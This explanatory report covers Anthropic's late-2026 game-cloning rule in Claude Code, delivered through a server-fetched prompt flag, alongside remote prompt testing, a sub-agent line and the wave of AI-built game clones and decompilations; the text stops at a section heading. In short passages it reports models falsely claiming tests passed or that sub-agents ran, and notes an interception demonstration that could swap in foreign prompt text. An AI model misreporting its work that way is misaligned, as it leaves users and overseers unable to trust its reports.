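# The Game-Cloning Rule in Claude Code's Instructions: Discovery and Confirmation, October–November 2026

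## Claude Code and the instructions it runs on

In late October 2026, the AI company Anthropic added two sentences to the hidden instructions of Claude Code, its coding agent, telling the model not to rebuild specific existing games, even under a new name. A YouTuber known as Chasm published the text on X and estimated that the rule had arrived around 27 October. Parreno (2026) quoted the post on 30 October in *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations*. Addy Osmani of Anthropic confirmed the change on X. Morri (2026), in *Claude Code ya no te va a recrear un juego que existe*, reported Osmani's explanation that using Claude to violate intellectual property goes against Anthropic's usage policy, the company's published rules on what customers may do with Claude. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Clamps Down On AI Game Clones In Strict Claude Update*, described legitimate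 developers as furious. Within days Anthropic relaxed the rule. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban* reported that Claude would now offer to build an original game in the requested genre.

### The program and its hidden text

Claude is a family of large language models, which take in and produce text. A model cannot open files or run programs on its own, but Claude Code lets it do both. Anthropic calls Claude Code an "agentic harness", meaning the layer around a model that supplies tools and manages the model's input. Claude Code usually runs in a terminal, the window where programmers type commands. The program runs on the user's machine but the model does not, so Claude Code sends the user's prompts to the model over the network, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*.

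Claude works in a loop, using the result of each action to choose the next. If a user asks it to fix failing tests, for example, it runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, edits them and runs the tests again.

At each step, the model works from its context window, which contains the conversation so far, file contents, command output, and instructions. Claude Code places a block of instructions called the system prompt at the front. In Anthropic's post *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), company employee Thariq Shihipar writes that the system prompt is meant to tell Claude "what product it's operating in and what it's doing".

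Users do not normally see this text. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic publishes the current and past system prompts of its consumer Claude apps, but not Claude Code's. Outsiders have to capture that prompt to read it. *Claude Code System Prompt* reproduces one such capture, from 9 December 2025. The prompt first tells the model that it is an interactive command-line tool for software engineering, then turns almost immediately to security work, listing what to help with and what to refuse.

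### One request, step by step

Suppose a user starts Claude Code in a project folder and types "build me a platform game". By then a good deal of text is already in place. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* walks through a sample session and gives a size for each piece in tokens, the word fragments that models process:

| Order | Text | Who wrote it | Tokens in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
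| 1 | System prompt | Anthropic | 4,200 |
| 2 | Saved memory | Claude, in earlier sessions | 680 |
| 3 | Details of the machine and folder | Claude Code, automatically | 280 |
| 4 | Names of connected outside tools | The makers of those tools | 120 |
| 5 | One-line descriptions of skills (optional guides for particular tasks) | Whoever wrote each skill | 450 |
| 6 | Personal instruction file | The user | 320 |
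| 7 | Project instruction file | The user or the user's team | 1,800 |
| 8 | The request | The user | 45 |

In the sample, 7,850 tokens come before the user's 45-token request about a login bug, and more than half of them are Anthropic's own text. A request like "build me a platform game" is even shorter. Anthropic calls the counts representative, but a real session can look quite different. A user with no instruction files or saved memory would have written only the request.

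Both instruction files are named CLAUDE.md. They are plain text files for standing preferences, such as which commands build the project. Anthropic's *Give Claude context* explains that Claude Code delivers them as a user message immediately after the system prompt, not as part of it. A user can add text to the system prompt itself with a launch option, but has to include that option at every launch.

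Claude Code then sends the whole bundle to the model. For the platform game, the model might reply with a request to create a file, then another to run the result. Claude Code carries out each action, adds the outcome to the window and sends the enlarged bundle back. It also adds its own notes, which Anthropic calls system reminders. According to the company's documentation, a reminder may be the source if Claude follows "a rule you didn't write". The documentation gives the harmless example of a line crediting Claude as co-author of a code change.

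When a long session fills the context window, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, which can drop detailed instructions from early on, but the system prompt reloads in full. So if a developer explained at the start that the game was their own old design, the summary might shorten that explanation to a phrase some hours later, while any rule in the system prompt would remain word for word.

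The game rule reportedly entered in the first row of the table, before anything the user had written. It would not have stopped this request, because the rule as posted allowed genre games, and platform games are a genre.

### What can make Claude decline

A user who meets a refusal sees only that Claude would not do the work. Several quite different mechanisms can lie behind it.

Training, the deepest layer, shapes the model before any customer uses it. A trained reluctance to write, say, a password-stealing program remains with or without Claude Code, and changing it takes more training. The game rule was instead added to Claude Code's instructions. 3DM's *Anthropic调整Claude Code指令 限制复刻特定既有游戏* (2026) reported that the new sentences steer the model towards declining and do not weaken its ability to code. Claude Opus 5.5, the model to which Anthropic applied them, could write a copy of an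 old arcade game as well on 28 October as it could a week before.

The system prompt applies to a single product, and Anthropic can rewrite it overnight. It already prohibited some kinds of work before October 2026. The version captured in December 2025 instructed the model to refuse "destructive techniques, DoS attacks, mass targeting" and to require clear evidence of authorization before helping with tools that both attackers and defenders use.

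Project files and saved memory can have the same effect, but the user or the user's employer controls them. A games studio could write its own ban on imitating a competitor into a CLAUDE.md file, and a company can install such a file on every employee's machine in a way that individual settings cannot exclude. Saved memory is less obvious because Claude writes it from the user's past corrections, so a remark from last month may still affect its answers. Both are plain text, and the /memory command lists the instruction files in a session and opens the memory folder, so a user can check them quickly.

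Safeguards are separate checks that can stop or reroute a request even if the model would have complied. Claude Code's change log includes entries about them from these same weeks. On 30 October, Anthropic changed Claude Code to send flagged requests to another model, instead of refusing them, when a user's settings leave only an older Opus model or none to fall back on. An entry for 9 November concerns the wording users see on a "cyber safeguard block", which appears when a request looks like hacking.

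Early coverage conflated safeguards with the game rule. Parreno connected the rule with an Anthropic announcement about safety checks on every instruction, and reasoned that a check aimed at cyberattacks would also cover copyright infringement. Osmani's account, which describes two sentences in a prompt, does not support that reading.

The usage policy binds whoever signs up, and Anthropic can restrict or close an account that breaks it, whether or not the model wrote what the customer asked for. Osmani gave the policy as the reason for the two sentences, so they are one way of carrying it out, though a rough one. The model may fulfil a request that breaks the policy or refuse one that is well within it, so a refusal is not evidence of wrongdoing.

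### Why a sentence in a prompt is not a filter

A word filter checks each request against a list of words. If "Tetris" is on the list, the filter blocks a student's request for help formatting an essay about Tetris but allows a request for the falling-block puzzle with seven shapes. It gives the same result every time, and its developers can predict exactly what it will catch.

An instruction in a prompt has none of these properties. The model reads it along with everything else in the context window and produces an answer that fits the whole, so it can recognize the falling-block puzzle from a description without applying the instruction to the essay. But instructions are less reliable. Anthropic writes that Claude tries to follow users' CLAUDE.md files but that "there's no guarantee of strict compliance", especially where instructions are vague or contradict each other. The same caution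 ought to apply to a system prompt, since it is also text in the context window.

Claude Code has some controls that don't depend on the model's judgement. An administrator can forbid a particular command or block access to a folder, and the program then enforces the ban "regardless of what Claude decides to do". This works because software can match the name of a command or folder. It can't identify a copy of somebody else's game in the same way. Deciding whether a half-finished project about a jumping plumber is a recreation or just a platform game takes judgement, and a sentence in the prompt leaves that judgement to the model.

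Anthropic had already seen such sentences cause problems. In Shihipar's July 2026 post, the company said it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. One of the removed rules told Claude not to write code comments by default. This was usually good advice, since older models wrote many incorrect comments, but it was wrong for users with other preferences and for unusually complex code. Anthropic replaced it with an instruction to match the commenting style of the surrounding code. In transcripts of its own staff's sessions, Anthropic also found single requests in which the system prompt, skills and the user's wishes conflicted. Shihipar wrote that Claude generally worked out what the user meant but had to think harder to do so.

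The game rule was a new firm prohibition, added three months after the company had removed many others. The old rules guarded against poor code, and a better model needs fewer of those, but copyright still matters however good the model is. The weakness Shihipar described also affects the game rule, and is arguably worse there, because the surrounding code can show Claude how its owner likes comments but usually can't show who owns a game. 3DM reported complaints that Claude Code might refuse people who wanted digital versions of board games they had designed themselves. Under the rule, Claude has to be wary of such a user's word, and it normally has no way to check it.

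### Feature flags and the copies on a user's machine

If a system prompt shipped entirely inside the program, changing a line would require releasing a new version and waiting for people to install it. A company can avoid this with feature flags, which are named settings that its servers send to software already on users' machines to change what it does. Anthropic's *Environment variables* confirms that Claude Code turns on some features through flags it fetches from Anthropic.

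Software companies use flags mainly to release features cautiously. They can switch a feature on for their own staff, then for a small share of customers, then for everybody, and switch it off within hours if it breaks something. They can also run an A/B test, which compares users who get the change with users who don't. After a conversation with the Claude Code team in July 2026, Willison reported that features go to Anthropic's employees first and are released more widely only if the employees keep using them.

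Sentences in the prompt can follow a similar path. *Model-Specific Tuning and A/B Testing*, an outside analysis of Claude Code's source code from early 2026, describes several sentences written to correct the habits of one model, code-named Capybara. According to notes in the code, that model had a false-claim rate of 29–30%, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version. Anthropic responded by adding an instruction to report results faithfully and never claim that tests had passed when they had not. At the time, only employees had this instruction, because Anthropic removed it from the copies it shipped to customers. Another correction was marked for release to outside users once an A/B test had validated it.

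Those corrections were part of the program itself. But a flag can carry text as well as an on/off value, and the same analysis found an employee-only flag that could append text to the system prompt. The game rule reportedly reached customers in a similar way, through a flag named tengu_heron_brook.

How quickly a flag takes effect depends on caching, which means keeping a local copy of something to avoid fetching it again. In the early-2026 code, Anthropic's server works out the value of each flag for each user, and Claude Code stores the values in memory and on disk. When it needs a value, it looks in memory first, then on disk, then falls back on a default built into the program. It does not wait for the network, because its developers thought an old value was better than a frozen screen. The lookup function has "CACHED_MAY_BE_STALE" in its name. A periodic refresh replaces the whole stored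 set, so a flag that Anthropic deletes also disappears from the user's disk. According to a comment in the code, sessions that ran for a long time without a refresh had once failed to respond to an emergency switch.

Two people with the same version of Claude Code can therefore be working under different instructions at the same time, which makes it hard for outsiders to date a change more exactly than "around 27 October". Anthropic warns that a feature controlled by a flag may be missing from the first session after an installation or upgrade and appear in the next. Some sessions never fetch flags, including those where the user has turned off usage reporting and most that reach Claude through another company's cloud, such as Amazon Bedrock. On 6 November Anthropic added a setting that stops the fetching without turning off usage reporting and returns every flag to its built-in default.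 These settings all affect every flag at once, and a user who stops the fetching also loses features such as Remote Control. When a session does fetch flags, Claude Code stores the text from Anthropic's servers in a file on the user's disk. The user can open the file, but Claude Code never displays the text on the screen.

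## Instructions sent from Anthropic's servers, May to October 2026

Five months earlier, on 23 May 2026, Anthropic had opened the channel that reportedly carried the game rule, with version 2.1.150 of Claude Code. The release notes had one line: "Internal infrastructure improvements (no user-facing changes)".

The programmer matheusmoreira (2026) gave a fuller account in *Tell HN*, a post on the technology forum Hacker News. matheusmoreira often rewrites parts of Claude Code's system prompt on their own machine, so at every upgrade they have Claude reverse-engineer the new version and look for prompt text worth changing. This time, Claude found a way for new prompt text to arrive after installation.

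According to the post, Claude Code can get the text from two places. It requests some from an Anthropic server at startup and saves the response to disk. It also reads the feature flag tengu_heron_brook, which it refreshes in the background every 60 seconds. Any text returned becomes a section of the system prompt, alongside the core instructions on how Claude should behave. Earlier versions already had a place for such a section, but the code behind it always returned nothing. matheusmoreira traced the change to version 2.1.150 and posted a way for others to check. The title of GitHub issue 62061 includes the same version and flag.

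The post quotes no instruction that had come through the opening. If Anthropic had sent nothing yet, users would have noticed no difference and the release note was accurate that day, but it was still a poor description. Anthropic's changelog for the same month mentions a new colour palette for agents and changes to prompt text. On 1 May Anthropic told users it had removed a reminder about malware that could cause needless refusals in older models. On 11 May it announced that the prompt for summarizing long conversations now included a request to preserve sensitive user instructions. A way to add any text to the system prompt seems at least as worthy of a mention.

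People who relied on the notes could not have spotted it. A day after the new version's release, *Major Updates in Claude Code v2.1.149 to v2.1.150* (Ishikawa, 2026) said it contained only internal improvements. It advised readers to update as soon as possible because the previous version had fixed several permission bugs.

### Anthropic's reply and the opt-out

An Anthropic employee wrote in the thread of issue 62061 that the company sometimes tries changes to the system prompt on some of its users to "evaluate how a change impacts quality before fully rolling it out". *Claude Code reportedly blocks game clones*, an article on the website VPNLab.io, quotes this part of the reply. *Should Your Company Still Use Claude Code?* (2026), an essay on how businesses should govern the tool, says the tests also serve to avoid regressions, meaning changes that break something that used to work.

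The reply confirmed the substance of the report. But it was a comment under a bug report, and the essay points out that it was not a formal security advisory. Neither account mentions a promise to announce the tests or to publish the texts after a test ends.

The employee also told users how to opt out, using two settings. *Claude Code reportedly blocks game clones* explains that one of them also turns off usage reporting, error reporting and automatic updates, so a user who opts out may have to install updates by hand. The setting that Anthropic added on 6 November is narrower. Opting out does not delete text already saved on the user's disk. The larger problem is that the opt-out instructions were in a GitHub thread, where users who had never heard of the tests had no reason to look.

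### The line about sub-agents

In July some users noticed the effects of prompt text they had not written. Claude Code can start sub-agents, helper copies of the agent that each take on one job and report back to the main session. A team might have one sub-agent research a question while another reviews finished code for missing tests. The reviewer is useful partly because it did not write the code.

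Mercer (2026), in *Claude Code Opus 5 Not Using Subagents?*, describes GitHub issue 80988, a bug report of 24 July about version 2.1.219. According to the report, the system prompt for Claude Opus 5 had a new line telling the model not to call the tool that starts sub-agents unless the user requested it.

According to *Claude Code reportedly blocks game clones*, the line overrode project settings that required sub-agents. For example, if a project's instruction file required a reviewer sub-agent to check every large change, Claude would previously write the code and then start the reviewer. After the line was added, Claude tended to do the delegated work itself in the main conversation, so any review came from the same session that had written the code. Developers filed several reports of broken automation and of hours wasted before they found the cause.

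The exception for user requests should have prevented some of this. Claude Code delivers the project file as a user message, so a standing instruction in that file could reasonably count as a user request. Evidently, Claude did not always treat it as one. Mercer suggested rewriting such rules to state a request outright, because a vague rule such as "delegate when useful" leaves the model to decide whether anyone has asked. Naming the sub-agent in the prompt also satisfied the exception, but this is less helpful to a team whose automated jobs run overnight from instructions written months earlier than to someone typing prompts by hand.

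Tracing the fault was slow because many other causes were possible. Opus 5 was new, and a new model may delegate less. A permission rule might have blocked the sub-agent, or its definition file might have been in the wrong folder. Mercer's list of things to check also includes Claude saying it had delegated when no sub-agent had run, which a user would catch only by looking for the separate result.

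Some of the people who reported on GitHub asked Claude Code whether its system prompt contained instructions on a particular topic, and it quoted the extra section. Such answers need checking, since a model can misquote its instructions or make some up. The copy of the flag's text on the user's disk is better evidence.

Sources disagree about where the line came from. Enterprise DNA's *A Reddit user found a hardcoded instruction* treats it as part of the program, and Mercer also ties it to a particular version. The title of issue 80988 places it in the "heron_brook prompt section", the part of the prompt that the flag fills. The issue is the most specific of the three and probably right, although a new release could also have added a sentence to that section. Going back to an earlier version removes a sentence that shipped inside the program, but one sent from the server can still appear.

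Neither Mercer nor Enterprise DNA reports a reason from Anthropic, but cost is a plausible one. Enterprise DNA notes that developers were then enthusiastic about "fan-out", in which one agent splits a problem among many others working in parallel. Every extra agent uses more tokens, so a model that did this unasked could quickly use up a customer's allowance.

The issue was still open on 31 July. A comment on 29 October, about two days after the game rule's estimated arrival, reported that the line was gone from the latest releases, so it was removed sometime in those three months. Anthropic may have replaced the line with the game rule, but nobody has shown that, and the line could equally have disappeared weeks before the comment.

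### The argument over remote tests

The channel changed how quickly a new sentence in Claude Code's system prompt can reach users, whether all of them get it, and how easily outsiders can find it. It gave Anthropic little new power over the prompt's content, because the company already writes the prompt. Anthropic could have put the sub-agent line into an ordinary release, and most users would have received it automatically.

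The last of these explains why matheusmoreira was alarmed. Someone who takes each release apart can compare it with the one before and see every changed sentence. Text sent from a server leaves no earlier version to compare, because each refresh overwrites the copy on the user's disk.

A separate discovery made users more suspicious. Around 1 July, two developers independently found that Claude Code was marking some system prompts. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* describes the marks as barely visible changes to the date line that recorded a Chinese time zone or a connection through certain Chinese services. Anthropic acknowledged the marker and rolled it back, according to The Decoder and Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained*. Commenters on Hacker News thought it was meant to stop resellers and rivals who train their own models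 on Claude's answers.

Testing prompts on real users can catch problems that other checks miss. Anthropic published a postmortem of problems with Claude Code in spring 2026. One bug had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and the staff's own daily use, and the team needed over a week to confirm the cause. That bug was in ordinary code, and the effect of a sentence in a prompt is harder to predict. The postmortem also covers a system prompt change meant to make Claude Opus 4.7 less wordy.

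A trial on some users also limits the damage if a sentence causes problems. Testing on Anthropic's own employees, who get new features first, is a poor substitute because they are unlikely to have set up their projects in all the ways customers have. The July line hurt people with a particular kind of setup.

Anthropic can withdraw a bad sentence from its server without waiting for anyone to update, and Antunovic notes in *Claude Code Has a Remote Instruction Channel* that such a change reaches sessions already running. This speed is a weaker argument for the channel where users update automatically, because a correction in the next release would seldom have been far off. Claude Code's version number rose from 2.1.150 on 23 May to 2.1.310 by 30 October, an average of one a day. The channel helps more with people who stay on an old version or leave a session open for days. Somebody still has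 to notice a fault before anyone can correct it, which is harder when users don't know that a sentence has changed.

The longest criticism of the channel is a post by Antunovic, which also promotes a code-checking tool called LucidShark. Antunovic objects that Claude Code's behaviour can change with no new version and no changelog entry, but does not call the channel a vulnerability. If Anthropic altered the instruction on crediting Claude as co-author of a code change, a company that relies on those credits for its records might find out only when it reviewed them much later. Automated pipelines are even more exposed, because nobody is watching the session when Claude starts to behave differently.

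The example is hypothetical, but the sub-agent line did much the same thing two months after the channel opened. It also undermines one of Antunovic's remedies, which is to write a team's rules into CLAUDE.md, where a remote update cannot overwrite them. The developers who complained in July still had their files intact, but Claude followed the sub-agent line instead. Antunovic's second remedy, checking Claude's code with a tool that doesn't depend on Claude, is sounder. This would catch a bug that got through because there was no reviewer, but it wouldn't help with a refusal, which leaves no code to check.

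If Claude deletes the wrong file, a company investigating the incident can no longer tell from the version number alone what instructions Claude had that day. *Should Your Company Still Use Claude Code?* explains that Claude Code can log the full content of its requests, which would include the system prompt, but that this logging is off by default. Turning it on also copies whole conversations into the company's logs, possibly with source code and private data, and the company must then protect those logs.

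According to the essay, a new sentence in the prompt cannot override the permission rules and can only change what Claude tries to do with the access it has. This limits the danger much more for a user who approves each command than for one who has turned off the approval prompts to save time. A researcher also published a demonstration that someone able to intercept the connection could replace Anthropic's text with their own.

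Most of these objections concern secrecy, and Anthropic could meet them without giving up the tests. It could publish the text it sends to Claude Code, as it does the system prompts of its consumer apps, and wait until after a test if announcing it beforehand would distort the result. The essay proposes that companies ask before they buy whether they can see prompt experiments, how long a flag lasts, and whether they can turn the experiments off. It accepts that Anthropic may have good reasons for running them, but argues that good reasons do not by themselves make this control acceptable.

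The employee's reply in May had explained the channel as a way of testing quality, but Osmani gave the usage policy as the reason for the game rule. A user who had accepted the May explanation had little reason to expect the same channel to carry a ban on a kind of work. The text on a user's disk does not show whether an instruction is a week's trial or a lasting rule. The opt-out does not distinguish between the two either, and *Claude Code reportedly blocks game clones* points out that it closes only this channel and leaves the usage policy in force.

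## AI-made copies of existing games by October 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, the model the game rule applied to, on 22 September 2026. Kotaku's *The Video Game Industry’s Vibe-Coded Future* (2026) traced to that date a surge of unofficial ports, which are versions of a game adapted to run on another kind of machine. Publishers were sending legal threats by the start of October, almost four weeks before the rule appeared.

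### Games from a few sentences

On 28 October, about a day after the rule's estimated arrival, Simon Willison published *The October inflection point for vibe game development* (Willison, 2026), a post on how good the model had become at making games. It describes four browser games that Claude had built in the previous few weeks: Tree Appreciator, Emberwick, Battle Drones and Pumpkin Farmer (also called Quarter Sun Cove). Willison "vibe coded" them, which means describing what the software should do and never looking at the code.

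Claude built Tree Appreciator from one two-sentence prompt. Willison asked for a game about appreciating the differences between two computer-generated trees and told Claude to think hard about making it fun and beautiful. Claude returned a finished spot-the-difference game and, without being asked, added a "herbarium" for collecting completed trees.

Emberwick, a fantasy role-playing game seen from above, took more rounds of requests. Willison first asked for a village where a building's walls turn transparent when the player enters. He then asked for hills, basements joined by tunnels, and a cave with a sleeping troll. Both games came from the ordinary Claude chat, so a rule in Claude Code's prompt would not have applied to them, and it would have allowed them anyway because they were original games.

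Willison writes that models had improved at 3D modelling, music and game design. The improvement in game design was the surprising one, because models had long been able to produce something that looked like a game, but seldom one that was fun to play. In August, Willison had given Claude Fable 5 an old tweet describing a raccoon heist game and thought it did "a pretty good job". In October, telling Opus 5.5 to "Make it a LOT more fun" was enough to improve Battle Drones. This is one experienced programmer's opinion, not a test, though several people Willison met at a technology gathering reported the same. Willison's impression was that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could also build a game, but was worse at making it fun.

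Somebody copying an existing game needs even less from the model, because another person has already worked out what makes it fun.

### Rebuilding, decompiling and modding

People used the word "port" that autumn for several kinds of work that start from different material.

To copy a game, someone watches or plays it, then has a model write new code that behaves the same way. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that small developers complained of "clean room" clones, made without looking at the original code. *5小时扒光创意流水线量产，AI复刻正在逼死原创游戏* (Huxiu, 2026) explains why this is quick for a simple game. A puzzle game has a small number of possible states, such as the angle of a block, and a few conditions for moving from one to the next. A strong model can work these out from five minutes of clear video and write them for a standard game engine such as Unity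 or Godot, which already handles collisions and cameras. This takes hours, where doing it by hand took weeks. When the Swedish developer Freya Holmér posted a video of a rotating Tetris prototype, somebody else had a playable version online in under five hours, before Holmér had finished working out the rules.

A finished game ships as machine code, which people can barely read, and a decompiler tries to recover source code from it. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* describes the strictest kind, matching decompilation, which aims to produce code that the original compiler turns into a file identical, byte for byte, to the one that shipped. Volunteers used to spend hours adjusting a single function to make it match. The task suits AI agents because the result either matches or it doesn't, so an agent can write a version, compare it and try again for hours without a person checking the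 work.

Many projects publish only the recovered code. They leave out the copyrighted art and sound, and players must supply their own legally obtained copy of the game (Scullion, 2026, *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing*). Static recompilation is a shortcut in which a tool translates the machine code into a program for another system. It can produce a basic working port without anyone having to understand the code, but adding anything new is hard.

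Modding changes an existing game, for example by adding a character or a level. AI made it easier to go much further. Bhutia's *Why Anthropic Stopped Claude From Cloning Games* describes ArkWeb, which appeared on GitHub in October and lets Spider-Man swing through the Gotham of Batman: Arkham Knight. ArkWeb combines two games from different publishers into a new one, though Bhutia discusses it as a mod.

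Opus 5.5 seems to have sped up a trend that was already under way. According to TechSpot, many of the decompilations in the headlines rested on five or six years of volunteers' work, and AI mostly finished the last stretch, where such projects had tended to stall. The tools had also improved. Claude wasn't the only model involved, and Koebler names GPT-6 Astra as one that had made decompiling trivially easy. Rebuilding games was also common before September. *AI Is Already Generating A Flood Of Indie Game Clones* (Zwiezen, 2026) reported in July on a developer who said people had used AI to copy her unfinished game.

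### Fallout, Call of Duty and Super Mario 64

On 28 September a user called ChrisFirst posted a clip of Fallout: New York, an attempt at a Fallout browser game coded with Opus 5.5. It took no files from the originals, and ChrisFirst wrote that code generated "every building, weapon, face and sound". But the project used the Fallout name and familiar parts of the series, including the Pip-Boy, a wrist-worn computer. The post drew more than 3.5 million views. Kotaku's *Activision And Bethesda Crackdown On GenAI MW2 And Fallout Projects* (2026) reported that ChrisFirst abandoned the project on 1 October and posted a picture of what appeared to be a legal demand from Bethesda, which owns the series. The headline of GamesRadar+'s *Bethesda kills AI fan's viral Fallout game, much to their chagrin* quoted ChrisFirst's reply that Bethesda should make a Fallout game "so I don't have to".

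On 30 September, Maurice Heumann reported that 17 AI agents, running in parallel, had nearly finished decompiling the PC version of Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 (2009). Heumann wrote that the game was fully playable and had only a few visible bugs left, but did not name the AI model in the post. X soon disabled the video clip in the post after the copyright owner reported it, and the link to the site said to host the code stopped working.

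Activision, which publishes Call of Duty, then sent a DMCA notice over two browser versions of its Black Ops games by the developer Luckey Faraday, and both disappeared. A DMCA notice is a formal demand under US copyright law that a website take something down. Loupia (2026), in *Activision fait retirer des versions IA de Call of Duty*, reports that Faraday made the two versions with AI coding agents as non-commercial hobby projects. One, Claude of Duty: Vibe Slops II, imitated the multiplayer mode of Black Ops II, and the player faced six computer-controlled opponents on two of that game's maps. Faraday called both versions ports, while Loupia calls them reconstructions. GameBrief's *Call of Duty Browser Game Ports Taken Down by Activision* (2026) says that Activision had never licensed them.

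Oliver Sauter used Claude to make a multiplayer browser version of Nintendo's Super Mario 64. X disabled part of his post after a copyright report, but Parker (2026), in *The Vibe-Coders Have Come For Nintendo, And Obviously This Won’t End Well*, found that the page with the game was still up on 13 October. Parker thought a port's survival depended mainly on where people could download it. A PC version of the much newer Super Mario Odyssey circulated only through the chat service Discord, where getting something removed takes longer than reporting a post on X.

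Kotaku reported that by mid-October, GitHub's public log of DMCA requests contained many takedown notices about AI-coded games, and posts on X were attracting legal notices hourly. On 29 October, Antipov (2026) wrote in *Хотели ИИ — получили ИИ-клоны Minecraft, Call of Duty и Fortnite* that Microsoft and Epic, the publisher of Fortnite, were sending notices in batches.

All these notices came after somebody had built the copy, and often after millions of people had seen it. An instruction to the model applies earlier, when the user asks for the copy. The notices also went to individuals and the sites hosting their work. At the start of October, no big game publisher had sued an AI company, though some Hollywood studios had.

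Publishers may also try to make their games harder to copy. Luke Dicken, who led AI research at the publisher Take-Two until April 2026, told Kotaku that developers and publishers should take "decompile-and-port" seriously. Dicken expected more intrusive copy protection and a push towards streaming, "since nobody can decompile what they can't get their hands on". Much of the burden of these measures would fall on paying customers. Dicken also thought AI companies were selling their models below cost, which made the problem larger.

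### Clones on Steam

Small studios also worried that a copy would be released before the original. The best-documented case began on 22 August, when Nas, a developer at Studio Bitdot, posted a clip of a game about finding one needle among five million pieces of hay. The clip spread widely, and within a week the game, Needle In A Haystack Simulator, had a page on Steam, Valve's PC game store, as did some imitators. *AI Cloners Are Here. Are Indie Devs Cooked?* (zukalous, 2026) reports that one clone had a demo out, and another went on sale in full, before Nas could release the original.

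In *Devs Behind Needle In A Haystack Clone Complain Their Clone Has Been*, Parker (2026) counted at least fourteen clones on Steam by 18 October. The count is not limited to AI-made clones, since people have always been able to imitate a simple game by hand. According to Huxiu, some of the copies disclosed the use of AI in their store descriptions, but Parker saw no sign of AI use in one of the best known, NoGlyph's Needle In A Haystack.

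NoGlyph then accused another imitator, Little Field Studios, of copying its code. It said the rival game contained 13 of its classes (named blocks of code) and its error messages, one of which referred to a component the rival game lacked. NoGlyph's lead developer counted 39 byte-for-byte identical methods. Parker calls this a telltale sign of decompiling with Claude. If NoGlyph's account is right, it is strong evidence of copying, but it does not show which tool the copier used or whether AI was involved.

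Some developers responded by showing less of their work. Free demos are a main way small studios find players, and Steam runs a regular event for them called Next Fest. The makers of the horror game Drunken Goddess Reflux cancelled their demo shortly before the October event and turned to a lottery instead. Digital Sun Games cancelled a public test of its game ReVamp. *Game Developers Fear That Thieving AI Vibecoders Will Make Free Game Demos* (Grayson, 2026) quotes a developer who said that being unable to work in the open was "a real blow". The studios that cancelled lost publicity, whether or not anybody would have copied their games.

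For most of them, the fear was probably greater than the danger. zukalous, who writes about marketing games, argues that a harmful clone is likely only when the idea has already gone extremely viral, the art style is generic, and other games have already explored the genre. The haystack game fits this description well, while a story-driven game with distinctive art does not. Clones can even help the original. *Indie devs behind viral fishing game say "AI slop" clones helped promote* (Rowe, 2026) reports that the game's developers said in June that the copies had promoted the real one. But their game was already a hit, and a studio may not benefit if copies reach the shop before its own game does.

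Huxiu reports that Valve declined to act as a regulator of technology and advised developers to make their games more complex. This is hard for a developer whose game is built around a single joke about hay.

### Objections from the decompilation community

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who had been decompiling games for years. On 15 October the website decomp.dev, which indexed decompilation projects and tracked their progress, announced that it would close. Its pseudonymous administrator, Encounter, accepted that AI could speed up the work considerably with human guidance and review, but objected to how people were using it. Some copied the code of a volunteer project that was still in progress and had AI "finish" it, contributing almost nothing to the original. Others rushed to release barely working ports of games that volunteers were still decompiling.

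Scullion quotes Encounter's view that decompilation is "primarily for research". The volunteers wanted to know how a game worked, and a port was a welcome extra. With AI, people can make a port without learning how the game works. Decomp.dev's progress counters kept people motivated when every fraction of a percent took effort, but Encounter wrote that they now encouraged people to use up their AI allowance to raise a number.

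DarioSamo, who led a fan-made PC port of Banjo-Kazooie, called AI-generated ports "a race to the bottom" and disowned an AI-generated port of the sequel, Banjo-Tooie. TechSpot's *Banjo-Kazooie PC port developer blasts AI vibe coding* describes DarioSamo as a major figure in the fan-port community.

Preservation is a better argument for the AI projects. Koebler notes that archivists decompile games to recover code that might otherwise be lost. Bhutia cites an estimate that 87 percent of games launched before 2010 are "critically endangered", and sees modders as preservationists because they keep old games playable on new machines. That view of modders is Bhutia's own, not a preservation group's. The preservation argument supports porting an abandoned game much better than it supports making a browser copy of one still on sale. A hurried port also preserves less than a careful decompilation,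 because it may run today but be impossible to repair later.

### The usage policy and the book settlement

GamesRadar+'s *Amid Steam's battle with AI clones, Claude stops users from "recreating" games* quotes Osmani's account of the usage policy, in which what matters is whether the user infringes intellectual property. A studio remaking its own old game would not break the policy, nor would someone with a licence from the owner, although both would be recreating a specific existing game.

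The ban on infringement also extends beyond games. Koebler reported that AI-coded imitations of Adobe's creative programs and Microsoft Office were also going viral in mid-October, but the two sentences Anthropic added mention only games.

Some commentators looked for the rule's motive in an older copyright dispute. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that training AI on copyrighted books was fair use, but that Anthropic had infringed copyright by keeping a library of more than 7 million pirated books. That September, the company agreed to a settlement that included paying $1.5 billion. *Claude Code Now Blocks Replication of Existing Games* (Blake, 2026) presents the game rule as a lesson from that case, but the link is Blake's inference.

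## How the game rule was found, 27 to 31 October 2026

Chasm published the game rule on X at 12:01 a.m. Pacific time (07:01 UTC) on 30 October. This time comes from the number in the post's web address, which X derives from the moment of posting. 3DM, which took its account from the Japanese gaming site 4Gamer, gives the same date in US Pacific time.

The post opened with "ANTHROPIC IS CRACKING DOWN ON VIDEO GAME REWRITES". Chasm wrote that Anthropic's servers had started sending Claude Code a new rule around 27 October, under the flag tengu_heron_brook, and that no setting could turn it off. The post also gave what Chasm called the full rule, which included the words "Don't build a recreation of a specific existing game". *Claude Code reportedly blocks game clones* reports that Chasm attached a screenshot of a Claude Code configuration file as evidence.

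Finding the channel in May had required taking the program apart. To see what Anthropic was sending through it, a user only had to open a text file on their own computer and search for the flag's name, which had been public on Hacker News and GitHub for five months. Chasm did not say what prompted the search.

### Where the 27 October date comes from

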